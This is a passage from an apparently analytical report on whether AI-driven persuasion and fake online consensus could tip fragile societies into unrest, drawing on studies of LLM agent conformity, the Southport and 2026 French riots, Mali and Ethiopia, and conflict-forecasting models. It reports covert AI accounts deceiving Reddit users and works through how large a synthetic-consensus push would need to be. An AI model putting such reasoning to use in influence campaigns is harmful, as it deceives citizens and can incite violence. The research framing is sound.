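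The researchers then added committed agents, which always used a different letter. The critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had already adopted. In the 2% case the group had 48 members, so one committed agent was in effect enough. With one model, groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The agents often had no preference between the letters when tested alone, but developed one as they played.

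De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used political and everyday opinions instead of letters. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, generally in groups of 50 agents. At each step, one agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and chose which side to support. The probability that it chose the first side closely followed

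P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where m is the first side's lead, β is how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its own leaning. The group's average opinion then settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. This is the conformity model again, with K = β and H = βh.

Groups of AI agents can therefore get stuck on the side they would not have chosen from an even start, which the researchers call collective misalignment. According to the fitted equation, this could happen for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B and for about 30% with the ChatGPT model they tested. In one Gemma example, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 tipped its opinion on a question about gender, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. In some other cases, a share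 of stubborn agents below 10% was enough to cause a lasting change.

De Marzo and colleagues point out that each agent reacts to the majority it sees, even if that is not the true majority. A group smaller than the critical mass could therefore tip a population by posting far more than everyone else. This is the clearest support for synthetic consensus as a mechanism, though it comes from AI agents rather than people.

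A convention that resists replacement by one alternative may still be replaced by another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the critical mass for every pair of competing labels in populations built from four language models, using equations for very large populations and checking the results against simulations. In one model's population, a committed group of 3% could replace one label with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. Some changes were impossible with a committed group of any size.

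Flint and colleagues found that a committed group could sometimes make a difficult change with a smaller total commitment by first moving the population to a third label that was easier to reach. However, fewer than 10% of the two-step routes had this advantage over the direct change. Timing was also hard to get right. When three labels were competing and the committed group stopped early, the third label took over instead of the intended one in 3% to 13% of cases.

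These studies are more useful for understanding groups of AI agents than for predicting human revolts. The critical mass depended heavily on the model, ranging from 2% to 67% in nearly the same game, so none of these figures can be assumed to hold for people. Each group also contained copies of a single model, so its members were much more alike than people are. Ashery and colleagues say that if such effects prove specific to language models, researchers will need extra care in using AI agents to simulate human societies. Swarm operators could also have a problem, since a swarm's members might tip one another away from their instructions.

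### People among AI accounts

A few experiments have put real people in groups with several AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people from Britain and the United States discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual statements, people changed their answers fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them, and a single dissenter had the least effect. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

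This is relevant to unrest because the number of neighbours who will march tomorrow is a question of fact, and people may be more willing to accept a crowd's answer to that than its opinion of the president. But the sessions lasted about half an hour and the participants had nothing at stake. Many participants also became suspicious when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted. They often inferred that the agents were working together, and held on more firmly to their original view.

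In Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, groups of 24 had to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, random partners wrote descriptions and learned how similar they were. The researchers varied how many members of the group were AI agents:

| AI agents among the 24 | Final agreement | Change from the all-human group |
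|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 | 0.751 | +8% |
| 8 | 0.534 | −23% |
| 12 | 0.594 | −15% |
| 18 | 0.725 | +4% |

When the group had only a few agents, they adapted to the humans and helped the group agree. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement fell. With 18 agents the group agreed again, but on the kind of description the agents used, such as a list of triangles and squares where people might have seen a rabbit.

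Participants were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed was an AI. This resistance disappeared in the groups with 18 agents, even though people in those groups were less satisfied with the final description. They seem to have conformed without being persuaded, as the theory of synthetic consensus predicts. The evidence is thin because each of those groups had only six humans.

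The agents in this experiment were not trying to promote anything. In a separate test, the researchers told eight agents to stick to their own descriptions, and the group's agreement fell by another 10%. Eight out of 24 is above the 25% that overturned a convention in the naming game with people, but here the minority produced more disagreement instead of a new consensus. That could still help an operator who only wanted to stop people from coordinating.

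AI participants do not always divide people. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), 25 participants in a network repeatedly chose and revised statements on a divisive topic. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarized than all-human networks, though the researchers call the result preliminary.

The best field evidence on fake approval predates modern AI. In an experiment reported in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing website a single fake positive vote. Those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average, because later readers followed the early vote. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. The experiment shows that false signs of approval can influence people in ordinary life, but rating a comment is a small act,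 and the researchers did not measure what readers thought the wider public believed.

People do not reliably spot AI accounts. University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of a Reddit debating forum, and the forum's moderators made this public in April 2025. The experiment tested persuasion, so it cannot show whether a fake majority would have changed what members thought others on the forum believed. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, asks why Reddit, which could detect the accounts during the study, banned them only after the moderators complained. Since then, volunteer moderators have been banning bots and communities have been setting their own rules.

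### From the screen to the street

People are likely to trust a brother or colleague they know offline more than a stranger's account. The 9% figure from the conformity model assumed that people give fake voices the same weight as real ones. If people give each fake voice half the weight of a real one, the accounts have to make up about 16% of everything people hear, and at a tenth of the weight they have to make up about half. The operation would therefore have to be very large only if people gave fake voices much less weight than real ones, and nobody has measured how much less weight people give them when deciding whether to risk arrest.

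Many people would not see the accounts. The October paper reports that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders are online, and they may repeat on the radio or in conversation the claims they read there. Listeners would then hear a claim from someone they trust, without the clues that might have exposed it as artificial.

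People can also check claims about a protest by seeing how many turn up. If fake accounts promise 10,000 people in the main square and only 50 come, the deception is exposed and the next call will be less convincing. It succeeds only if enough people believe it on the first day to produce a real crowd. A false claim that most citizens think an election was stolen is harder to check, because nobody can see what other citizens privately believe. Synthetic consensus may therefore be better at changing perceived opinion over months than at filling a square overnight.

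Believing that others will march can keep people at home. Before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang asked more than a thousand university students how many of their fellow students would take part, then told a random subset how many were planning to go. Students became less likely to march if they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that it would be lower.

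This result is a serious problem for the simplest account of fake majorities, because it suggests that expecting a large crowd can lead people to stay home and let others protest for them. The Hong Kong march was legal and fairly safe at the time, so participants had little need of safety in numbers. Where police may shoot, expecting a large crowd could instead encourage people to join. An operator who faked a majority to increase turnout, without knowing which effect was stronger, could reduce it instead.

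## Whether AI persuasion could push a fragile society over a threshold

Chatbots can change people's minds, and fake accounts may change what people think their neighbours believe, but a change of mind is still a long way from a revolution or a civil war. AI persuasion could push a fragile society over a threshold only if five things are true of that society at the same time:

1. It has an alternative stable state, such as civil war, that would sustain itself once it began.
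2. It is already near the threshold between its present state and that one.
3. AI can supply a push that is large enough, reaches enough people and lasts long enough.
4. Opposing forces, such as the government's own messages and the police, do not cancel the push.
5. AI adds something that human agitators would not have supplied anyway.

A country can meet some of these conditions and fail others. AI could reach almost everyone in Denmark, but it is hard to name a form of instability that Denmark is close to. South Sudan has been through a civil war since its independence in 2011, but most of its people are offline.

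### A second state, and a society close to it

The best evidence for alternative stable states comes from small settings, such as bank runs and the naming game. For whole countries, the strongest candidate is what the economist Paul Collier calls the conflict trap. Civil war ruins an economy and leaves behind weapons and men who know how to use them, which makes another war more likely. But repeated wars could also come from a lasting cause, such as a state too weak to police its own territory, even if one war did nothing to bring about the next. In many countries, Braha's search for phases of unrest found only one. Some countries plausibly have a second stable state, but nobody has a dependable list of them.

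Some country is probably near a threshold at any given time. Sri Lanka's president fled from protesters in 2022, Bangladesh's prime minister did the same in 2024, and Nepal's prime minister resigned in 2025 after two days of deadly protests. But a society cannot stay that close to a threshold for long, because ordinary shocks keep arriving. In Nepal, the immediate trigger was the government's ban on social media. An AI campaign would make the difference only if it came before another shock pushed the society over the threshold.

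AI might therefore often affect when an upheaval happens more than whether it happens. The timing can still matter a great deal, because a government that survives another six months may hold an election or secure a loan that moves the country away from the threshold.

### How large the push would have to be

The conformity model from earlier, m = tanh(Km + H), gives a rough sense of scale. Persuasion experiments report effects on individuals, so H, the outside push, must also be expressed as an effect on one person. An undecided person with no peers to follow supports change with probability ½(1 + tanh H), which is 50% when there is no push.

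With peer pressure at K = 1.5, the calm state vanishes when the push toward change reaches H = 0.2075. That push would raise an undecided person's chance of supporting change by about 10 percentage points, to 60%. With K = 1.1, the calm state vanishes at H = 0.0205, which would raise the same person's chance by only about 1 point. Peer pressure produces the rest of the shift, since each convert makes change look a little more normal to everyone else.

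Those figures assume that the push reaches everybody and never weakens. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The middle column assumes that only 36% of people receive the push, about the share of people online in Africa. The last column assumes that everyone receives the push once and that 40% of it remains after a month, about what the British chatbot experiments found.

| Peer pressure K | Lasting push, everyone reached | Lasting push, 36% reached | Fading push, everyone reached |
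|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 points | 23 points | 25 points |
| 1.1 | 1 point | 3 points | 7 points |

The last column also needs an assumption about how fast people respond to one another. It uses

dm/dt = −m + tanh(Km + H)

with time in weeks, so that people take about a week to adjust to what others think. Once a push has gone completely, the rim between calm and upheaval lies at an even split. If the push fades before about half the population wants change, society slides back. With K = 1.5, a fading push that starts at 23 points raises dissent from 7% to about 25% over four weeks, and then dissent falls again. If people take a month to adjust instead of a week, even a push that starts at 40 points is too small.

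A steady push also has to last until half the population wants change. With K = 1.5, that takes about 15 weeks for a push of 12 points, which is slightly more than the minimum, and about three weeks for a push of 23 points. An operator who stopped a week too early would have wasted the money.

The measured effects of AI fall in the middle of this range. Chen and colleagues tested conversations that raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points after five weeks. If every adult in a country had such a conversation, the shift would be too small to tip a society with K = 1.5 and more than enough to tip one with K = 1.1. But few people accept an invitation to talk to a chatbot, and the hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had no clear effect.

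At K = 1.1, where a 1-point shift is enough to tip a society, AI has no special power, because a newspaper scandal or a rise in bus fares might cause a shift as large. A society that sensitive would probably have tipped already.

This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured K for any country and the model treats a change of opinion about college tuition as if it were a change in willingness to defy the police. It still shows which unknowns matter most. The required push changes tenfold between K = 1.5 and K = 1.1, so knowing how strongly people in a particular country follow one another, and how close they already are to the threshold, would tell us more than better measurements of how persuasive AI is.

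### Mali and Ethiopia

The October 2026 paper by Schroeder and colleagues on AI campaigns in Africa looks closely at Mali and Ethiopia. They chose Mali because its war, online politics and exposure to foreign influence make serious harm especially likely, and do not present it as typical of Africa. In Mali, the army, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, foreign governments and foreign military contractors all push their own accounts of the war online.

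Few people in Mali can check those accounts before they spread. In one survey of Malian journalists and media workers, about 68% were worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security and justice. Bloggers and activists report what journalists avoid, often from the front and often from sources that nobody can verify, and their claims can then gain authority through repetition.

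However, Mali's online audience is small. One snapshot of the country's Twitter network contained 56,505 accounts that researchers identified as Malian, fewer than one for every 350 people in the country. Malians abroad also wrote a substantial share of the posts. These emigrants can raise money and attract foreign attention, but they cannot join a crowd in Bamako from abroad.

Most news in the region travels by radio and word of mouth. Radio was the most widely used news source across the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025. A radio presenter can pass on a false online claim or decline to read it out. Schroeder and colleagues point out that corrections may not spread the same way, since fact-checks and warning labels stay online while people pass the rumour on by voice.

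Language models are still weaker in many African languages than in English, so an operator who wants an AI campaign to sound local usually needs local people. But the software that platforms use to find fake accounts and hate speech is also weak in those languages, so it is unclear whether this hinders attackers or defenders more.

It is also unclear which state AI would push Mali out of, since war began there in 2012 and soldiers seized power in 2020 and again in 2021. A campaign might do the most damage by keeping the country in its current state, for example by spreading stories of betrayal that wreck peace talks. Because officers decide who rules, a campaign to trigger a coup might only need to convince a few hundred soldiers that the public would welcome one, a far smaller audience than the model assumes. Nobody has tested this, and Schroeder and colleagues describe their Malian scenario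 as a forecast.

In Ethiopia, the government itself has the most developed online influence operation. During the 2020–2022 war in the northern region of Tigray, the government and its supporters, including Ethiopians abroad, used Twitter to present the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the nation's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial meddling. Research cited in the October paper describes a "media army" organized by the government, along with paid activists and influencers. More recently, former officials and pro-government accounts have promoted AI-generated images, video, voices and music in support of Ethiopia's campaign for access to the Red Sea.

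AI would make this existing organization cheaper to run and faster at testing messages. It would not have to create a movement from nothing, which is where human networks still matter most.

### When the government does the pushing

Ethiopia's example shows that governments can use AI persuasion to prevent an upheaval. Suppose a government's messages move an undecided person 5 points toward the existing order. With K = 1.5, its opponents then need a lasting push of 15 points instead of 10 to end the calm. Governments also have advantages their opponents lack, such as control of the phone networks, official accounts that people already follow and the power to arrest the other side.

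Stability that depends on such a campaign may be brittle, though. Suppose hardship has reached H = 0.3, well past the point where the calm state would vanish at K = 1.5, and the government's campaign offsets 0.1 of it. That leaves a net push of 0.2, just below the threshold, and only about 18% of people want change. If the campaign stopped, dissent would climb to 97%. Until then the country would have looked stable, even though its people were worse off than those of a country that had already tipped.

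Persuasion campaigns sometimes stop. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended a network of accounts linked to the government, and the government then blocked Facebook. Governments often shut down the internet to hold back protest, but a shutdown would also silence any AI accounts praising the president.

### Southport, 2024

In the summer of 2024, a false claim helped start the worst riots in England for more than a decade, and AI had little to do with it. On 29 July a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in the north-west. Within hours, people on X were sharing an invented name for the attacker and the claim that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, though he was born in Cardiff. A website that looked like an American news channel repeated the story.

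The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport. Riots spread to more than twenty towns and cities over the following week, and in Rotherham rioters tried to set fire to a hotel that housed asylum seekers.

The false story was a name and a sentence or two. Anybody could have written it, and it spread without the many versions a language model could have produced. It spread because people were looking for an explanation of a horrifying crime, the police had released little about the suspect, and some users with large followings passed it on. People did share AI-generated images hostile to Muslims during the riots, but the false name was already circulating by then.

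Correcting the story did not end the riots. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name the attacker, but some of the worst violence came the following weekend. By then the anger was about immigration more generally, and that anger had existed long before the attack. The riots died down after police arrested hundreds of people, courts began jailing rioters within days, and thousands of counter-protesters came out on 7 August. These responses stopped the unrest, and Britain's government and courts carried on as before.

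AI content has become far more common in Britain since then. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by a fact-checking charity, examined 112 false or misleading items from January 2025 to March 2026 that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times in all. It judged that 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, with serious unrest among the eight kinds of harm, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential. These are judgements of potential harm, made with a risk model, and the sample does not represent all AI content. A Southport-like rumour today would probably come with convincing fake photographs, but it is unknown whether more people would riot as a result.

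### France, 2026

The French protests of autumn 2026 are the first large European unrest in which AI-generated pictures circulated widely. Students had been demanding more money for education since mid-September, according to *Así se está utilizando la inteligencia artificial para desinformar sobre las protestas* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es. Anger over the cost of living widened the movement, and on 17 October the protests turned into widespread riots.

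False pictures of the riots circulated around the world. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, traced several of them for the Australian news agency AAP. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) covers an alleged assault about which Paris prosecutors had no information, and Bayo Pérez and Hernaiz (2026), in *No hay pruebas de que hubiera individuos con fusiles de asalto AK-47*, checked a rumour about guns. AI supplied some of the most-viewed fakes, but much of the rest used older methods:

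| False claim | What people shared as proof | Known views |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants hung Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower | AI-generated video | More than 6 million on X |
| Rioters stripped and robbed an elderly couple | AI-generated images | More than 3 million for one post |
| Looters emptied a French sports shop | Real video of a Los Angeles shop in 2023 | Not known |
| Street sellers were offering looted goods | Real video of vendors in Madrid, posted before the riots | Not known |
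| Men with AK-47 rifles joined the protests | A rumour that the authorities denied | Not known |

During the riots that followed the police killing of Nahel Merzouk in 2023, people shared a false story that American weapons from Ukraine were being used against French police. *Exaggeration, racism and xenophobia characterize disinformation on the demonstrations in France*, published by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers, traces the story's evidence to a photograph from 2012. Someone who wanted to show France in chaos in 2023 had to find an old picture that looked right, while in 2026 the same person could generate one with AI. But the themes of armed rioters and dangerous foreigners were the same, and old footage still worked. In a monthly brief from January 2026, EDMO (2026) counted AI-made or AI-altered content in 252 of 1,605 fact-checks, or 16%, which was a record but still a minority.

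An internal EU assessment covering 7 to 21 October found no evidence that Russia or any other outsider had started or worsened the protests in France, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua's *ЄС оцінив вплив Operation Overload на французькі заворушення* (2026). It did find that a covert Russian network, Operation Overload, had used the riots to spread false claims about immigration and government failure, as The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026) reports. Some of the network's videos imitated Western news outlets.

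According to the same report, the ten most popular posts by pro-Russian accounts on X from 16 to 18 October had 2.8 million views. Posts by accounts from the American MAGA movement had more than 49 million, and those by Israeli officials, media and influencers more than 35 million. Politicians and commentators posting openly under their own names got far more views than the covert network.

Alliance4Europe's *EU Unrest Report* (2026), from a group that tracks influence operations, agrees that the protests were French in origin. In its preface, the historian David Colon nevertheless sees Russia as working to stoke people's anger. He says the network, also known as Matryoshka, directed most of its output at the French protests after 17 October and put out ten false stories on 19 October alone, each in the style of a different news outlet. Its operators tag fact-checkers and ask them to investigate,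 because a published correction brings more attention. This is good evidence of intent and effort but not of influence, and most of the output came after the riots had begun.

The assessment's finding of "no evidence" also has limits. The assessment covered only foreign actors, so it excluded French citizens who used AI to promote or discredit the protests. It began three weeks after the students started protesting. France also has strong institutions and experienced police, so it is a poor test of what would happen in a fragile society.

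AI seems to have mattered most for how people interpreted the riots. Zaki (2026), in *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France*, describes an exceptional wave of false images and rumours that damaged the protesters' reputation, and names the French television channel CNews as the main outlet relaying them. A movement demanding more teachers loses support if the public thinks its members rob pensioners. Such false content would make fewer people willing to march, whereas the tipping argument assumes it would make more people willing.

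Fake pictures also gave the government a way to dismiss real ones, and a government facing angry citizens has an obvious motive to blame their anger on foreigners and machines. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that on 21 October President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated imagery about the riots but did not say which images he meant. French and Italian politicians blamed online manipulation for unrest in their countries, but the European Commission declined to act because it lacked evidence, according to Euronews' *Foreign actors exploited Europe's riots, did not start them* (2026).

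The closest example of a fake crowd came a few weeks earlier, in September, when many AI-generated videos on TikTok showed far-right protests in European cities, according to Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026). Such videos could mislead viewers about how many people share a cause, which is the belief that matters most in Kuran's and Lohmann's theories. But the protests that followed in France were about schools and prices, so they are not an example of fake protests leading to real ones.

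### What AI could add to human agitation

The Southport unrest needed almost no technology, and in France the accounts with the largest reach belonged to real people. Human agitators can also turn up in person, and they have friends who trust them. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute all of an AI-assisted campaign's effects to AI.

AI could matter more where human agitators are scarce. A police state can arrest a city's few skilled organizers, but it has no such power over software that runs abroad. Foreign governments have long been able to hire propaganda writers, but skilled writers who know a small country's slang and quarrels are hard to find, and AI reduces how many they need. AI also makes a persistent campaign cheaper, which matters because a push that fades has less effect in the calculation above.

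These advantages are largest in places where AI reaches the fewest people and works worst in the local language. This may change as more people go online and models improve. Schroeder and colleagues see the current gap in internet access as a chance to build safeguards before that happens.

### Slow damage

AI could also bring a society to a threshold without persuading anybody to revolt. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk, in contrast to decisive risk, in which one sudden event causes a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her argument that manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited harm, but together wear down a society's resilience until a further disturbance causes a collapse.

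In the conformity model, this amounts to a slow rise in H. With K = 1.5, hardship of H = 0.15 cuts the push needed to end the calm from 10 points to 3. An event unrelated to AI, such as a drought or a police shooting, could supply those 3 points. Investigators would find no AI campaign behind the resulting upheaval and might conclude that AI had played no part. Southport and France therefore provide little evidence about accumulative risk, because investigations and news reports concentrate on the days around the trigger.

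The idea is common among researchers. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 academic papers and concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative. But they recorded what the papers described without judging whether it was plausible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, name mass unemployment as one possible source of unrest and political upheaval. Lost livelihoods may matter more than lost trust here, since fact-checking cannot remove the grievance of people who have lost their income.

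The speed of change could do damage independently of its size. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that AI greatly reduces the effort of sending things to institutions, while the effort of dealing with them falls more slowly. In public consultations, one of their examples, officials can no longer use length or polish to judge how much people care once AI writes all the letters, even if every letter comes from a verified citizen.

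A rapid rise in AI-assisted appeals could overwhelm a public office. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 benefit appeals a week, and AI helps people file 1,100. The backlog grows by 100 a week, and after a year a new appeal waits about five weeks. If AI raises the number to 2,000, the wait after a year is 52 weeks. If the same increase took a decade, the office could hire staff or simplify its rules in time, so the danger comes from the speed of the increase, as in rate-induced tipping. People who wait a year for a decision on their rent may stop believing that the state works, and some of them will listen to those who want to replace it.

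An office can also use AI to decide appeals, which would shorten the queue, so institutions will not necessarily fall behind on submissions. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that citizens and courts may then be unable to find out why a machine refused a claim.

### Why the slow route may not run to the end

Jedlička objects that arguments like Kasirzadeh's treat society as passive and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Jedlička makes the same objection to the related idea of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over their own institutions. But people notice harm, get angry and organize against its cause. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ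 between countries, because the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb a shock to employment that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

This objection works well against any forecast of smooth, worldwide decline, and it fits the basin picture, which includes stabilizing feedback. It is weaker against the claim that some particular country could reach a threshold. Correction takes time, and the machine-breakers had little direct success. Where a government jails strikers and closes newspapers, the correcting feedback may be missing altogether, and such societies are often the fragile ones the argument is about.

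Jedlička does not expect calm either, because people who lose from AI could organize against those who profit from it, and the resulting conflict could be sharper than the gradual accounts describe. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society that people's expectations about advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. As in a bank run, the belief that something is coming can be enough to make people act. If a company lays off half its staff because of a bad business decision but the public blames AI, people will be angry at AI even though it did not cause the layoffs. A persuasion campaign could exploit that anger by telling people whom to blame, without having to invent a grievance.

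## How well unrest and state failure can be forecast

The danger from an AI persuasion campaign or any other push depends heavily on how close a country already is to a threshold. Governments and researchers have tried for decades to identify countries in danger, and their record shows how much warning has been possible so far.

Researchers have tried to answer different questions about unrest and state failure. An event forecast concerns one occurrence, such as a march in Santiago next Friday. An estimate of standing risk gives the chance of an event over a longer period, such as a 5% chance that civil war will begin in a certain country within two years. Detecting a loss of resilience means finding that a country recovers from shocks more slowly than it used to.

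Answering one of these questions well may not help with the others. Someone can forecast an announced march from its posters without knowing whether the government could survive it. A high standing risk, like fragility, does not mean that a country is close to a threshold. A rich, calm country could be losing resilience while its standing risk, estimated from its wealth and institutions, stays low.

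### Forecasting particular protests

The best-known attempt to forecast individual protests was EMBERS. A team led by Naren Ramakrishnan at Virginia Tech began running it in 2012 with money from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The software read tweets, news stories, blogs and economic figures, and issued warnings of protests in Latin America, each with a date, a place and a probability. It detected the surge of protest in Brazil in June 2013.

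Part of EMBERS searched for announcements of planned protests, which is a sensible way to forecast protests but doesn't indicate how a government would cope with them. EMBERS also dates from a time when researchers could collect tweets cheaply, and Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023.

### Four facts about a country

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues estimated countries' standing risk, trying to identify two years ahead which ones would become unstable. Working for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, they found 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. They counted civil wars, genocides, collapses of central authority and sudden moves away from democracy, but not peaceful transitions to democracy. By that definition, Tunisia's revolution, which killed fewer than a thousand people and led to elections,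 would not have counted as an onset of instability.

Their model uses only four facts about a country: its regime type, its infant mortality relative to the world average, whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. The researchers also tried inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports, but none of these was significant once the four facts were in the model.

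Regime type was the strongest predictor of instability. The riskiest regimes were partial democracies with factionalism, where leaders compete in elections but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of full autocracies in otherwise similar conditions.

To build the model, the researchers compared 117 onsets of instability with 351 cases from the same regions and years in which countries stayed stable. It classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases correctly. They then asked how an analyst using the model from 1995 to 2004 would have done. For each year they estimated the model from earlier data only, ranked the world's countries by risk, and treated the top fifth as alarms:

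| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

Each case is one country in one year. The model flagged 251 cases, including 18 of the 21 onsets, so only 7% of its alarms were right.

### Why an accurate model gives mostly false alarms

The alarms were mostly false because instability is rare. In this test it began in 21 cases and failed to begin in 1,225, which is odds of about 1 to 58. An alarm changes those odds by a simple rule:

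odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of onsets with an alarm ÷ share of stable cases with an alarm)

The model raised an alarm before 86% of onsets and in 19% of stable cases. The ratio of these rates is about 4.5, so an alarm raises the odds of an onset from 1:58 to about 1:13, a probability of 7%.

At the same accuracy, a much higher share of alarms, about 60%, were correct in the sample used to build the model, because the researchers had made onsets a quarter of its cases. In the riskiest tenth of that sample, 87% of cases became unstable. In the worldwide test, the riskiest tenth contained 14 onsets among roughly 125 cases, or about 11%. The 87% figure therefore overstates the risk to a real country in the riskiest tenth about eightfold.

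Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The model was right in 81% of all cases from 1995 to 2004, but predicting stability everywhere would have been right in 98% without ever giving a warning. For half of the alarms to be right, with the same 18 onsets caught, false alarms would have to fall from 233 to 18, or from 19% of stable cases to about 1.5%.

The count of false alarms is strict in that an alarm is right only if instability begins in exactly the year forecast. A country flagged as high-risk for seven years that collapses in the seventh adds six false alarms and one true one. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would become unstable within five years. Countries with an alarm were about 24 times as likely to become unstable as those without one. These estimates can help an aid agency decide where to keep staff for the next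 decade, but they are little help in deciding when to evacuate them.

The test was also easier than a real forecast because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four facts after studying the whole period to 2003, although they recalculated the weights using only earlier data. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems, and the paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time. A warning system could therefore get worse for years before anyone noticed, because there are only two or three onsets a year to check it against.

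### Systems that run today

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), developed by the Oslo peace research institute PRIO and Uppsala University, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. According to PRIO (2025), VIEWS bases its forecasts on past violence, socioeconomic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. For 2026 it forecast about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan. The Sudan forecast had more than doubled in a month as the situation there deteriorated.

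PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. That record is hard to judge without a comparison, because most wars last more than a year and copying the previous year's list might have worked about as well.

ACLED, an organization that records political violence around the world, runs a shorter-range forecasting system called CAST (Conflict Alert System). Every week it forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each country and province for each of the next six four-week periods. ACLED's *CAST methodology* lists inputs including recent violence, protests and riots, violence in neighbouring provinces, peace agreements, population, infant mortality and political institutions. A machine-learning model made up of many decision trees turns these into forecasts, and ACLED publishes the accuracy of earlier forecasts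 next to the new ones.

CAST uses protests and riots as inputs but does not forecast them. VIEWS's main forecasts cover deaths in conflicts that involve a state. Neither system therefore seems designed to predict the French riots of 2026, and a peaceful uprising that brought down a government might barely show up in their forecasts.

### The difficulty of beating "no change"

The simplest alternative to these systems is to forecast that next month will resemble this one. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, report that in an earlier competition to forecast changes in conflict deaths, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. That rule is usually right for a country at peace, and countries record no conflict deaths in 87% of months.

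The competition judged each forecast as a single number, which can hide a small chance of many deaths. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths could mean that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none. The next competition therefore asked 13 teams for the probability of every possible death toll in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organizers compared the forecasts with simple benchmarks, including one that always predicts zero deaths and one that uses a country's death tolls in the past 12 months as the possible tolls for each future month.

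The main score in that competition measures how far the forecast probabilities lie from what happened, and lower is better. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of 100 deaths next month and a 99% chance of none. Always forecasting zero would get an average score of 1, and forecasting the exact risk would get 0.99, so even perfect knowledge of a rare danger barely improves the score.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model entered in a forecasting competition, which covers Africa and the Middle East in 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres wide near the equator. Its forecasts, made up to a year ahead, consistently beat benchmarks based on past conflict, but by small margins. In a simulation, margins of that size reflected sizeable differences in forecast quality. The model was clearly better in countries and years with some violence, while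 the benchmarks ranked better in countries without any.

Forecasting systems can now outperform simple rules, mostly because they are more accurate in places where people are already fighting. Mittermaier and colleagues say that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out.

### First outbreaks in calm countries

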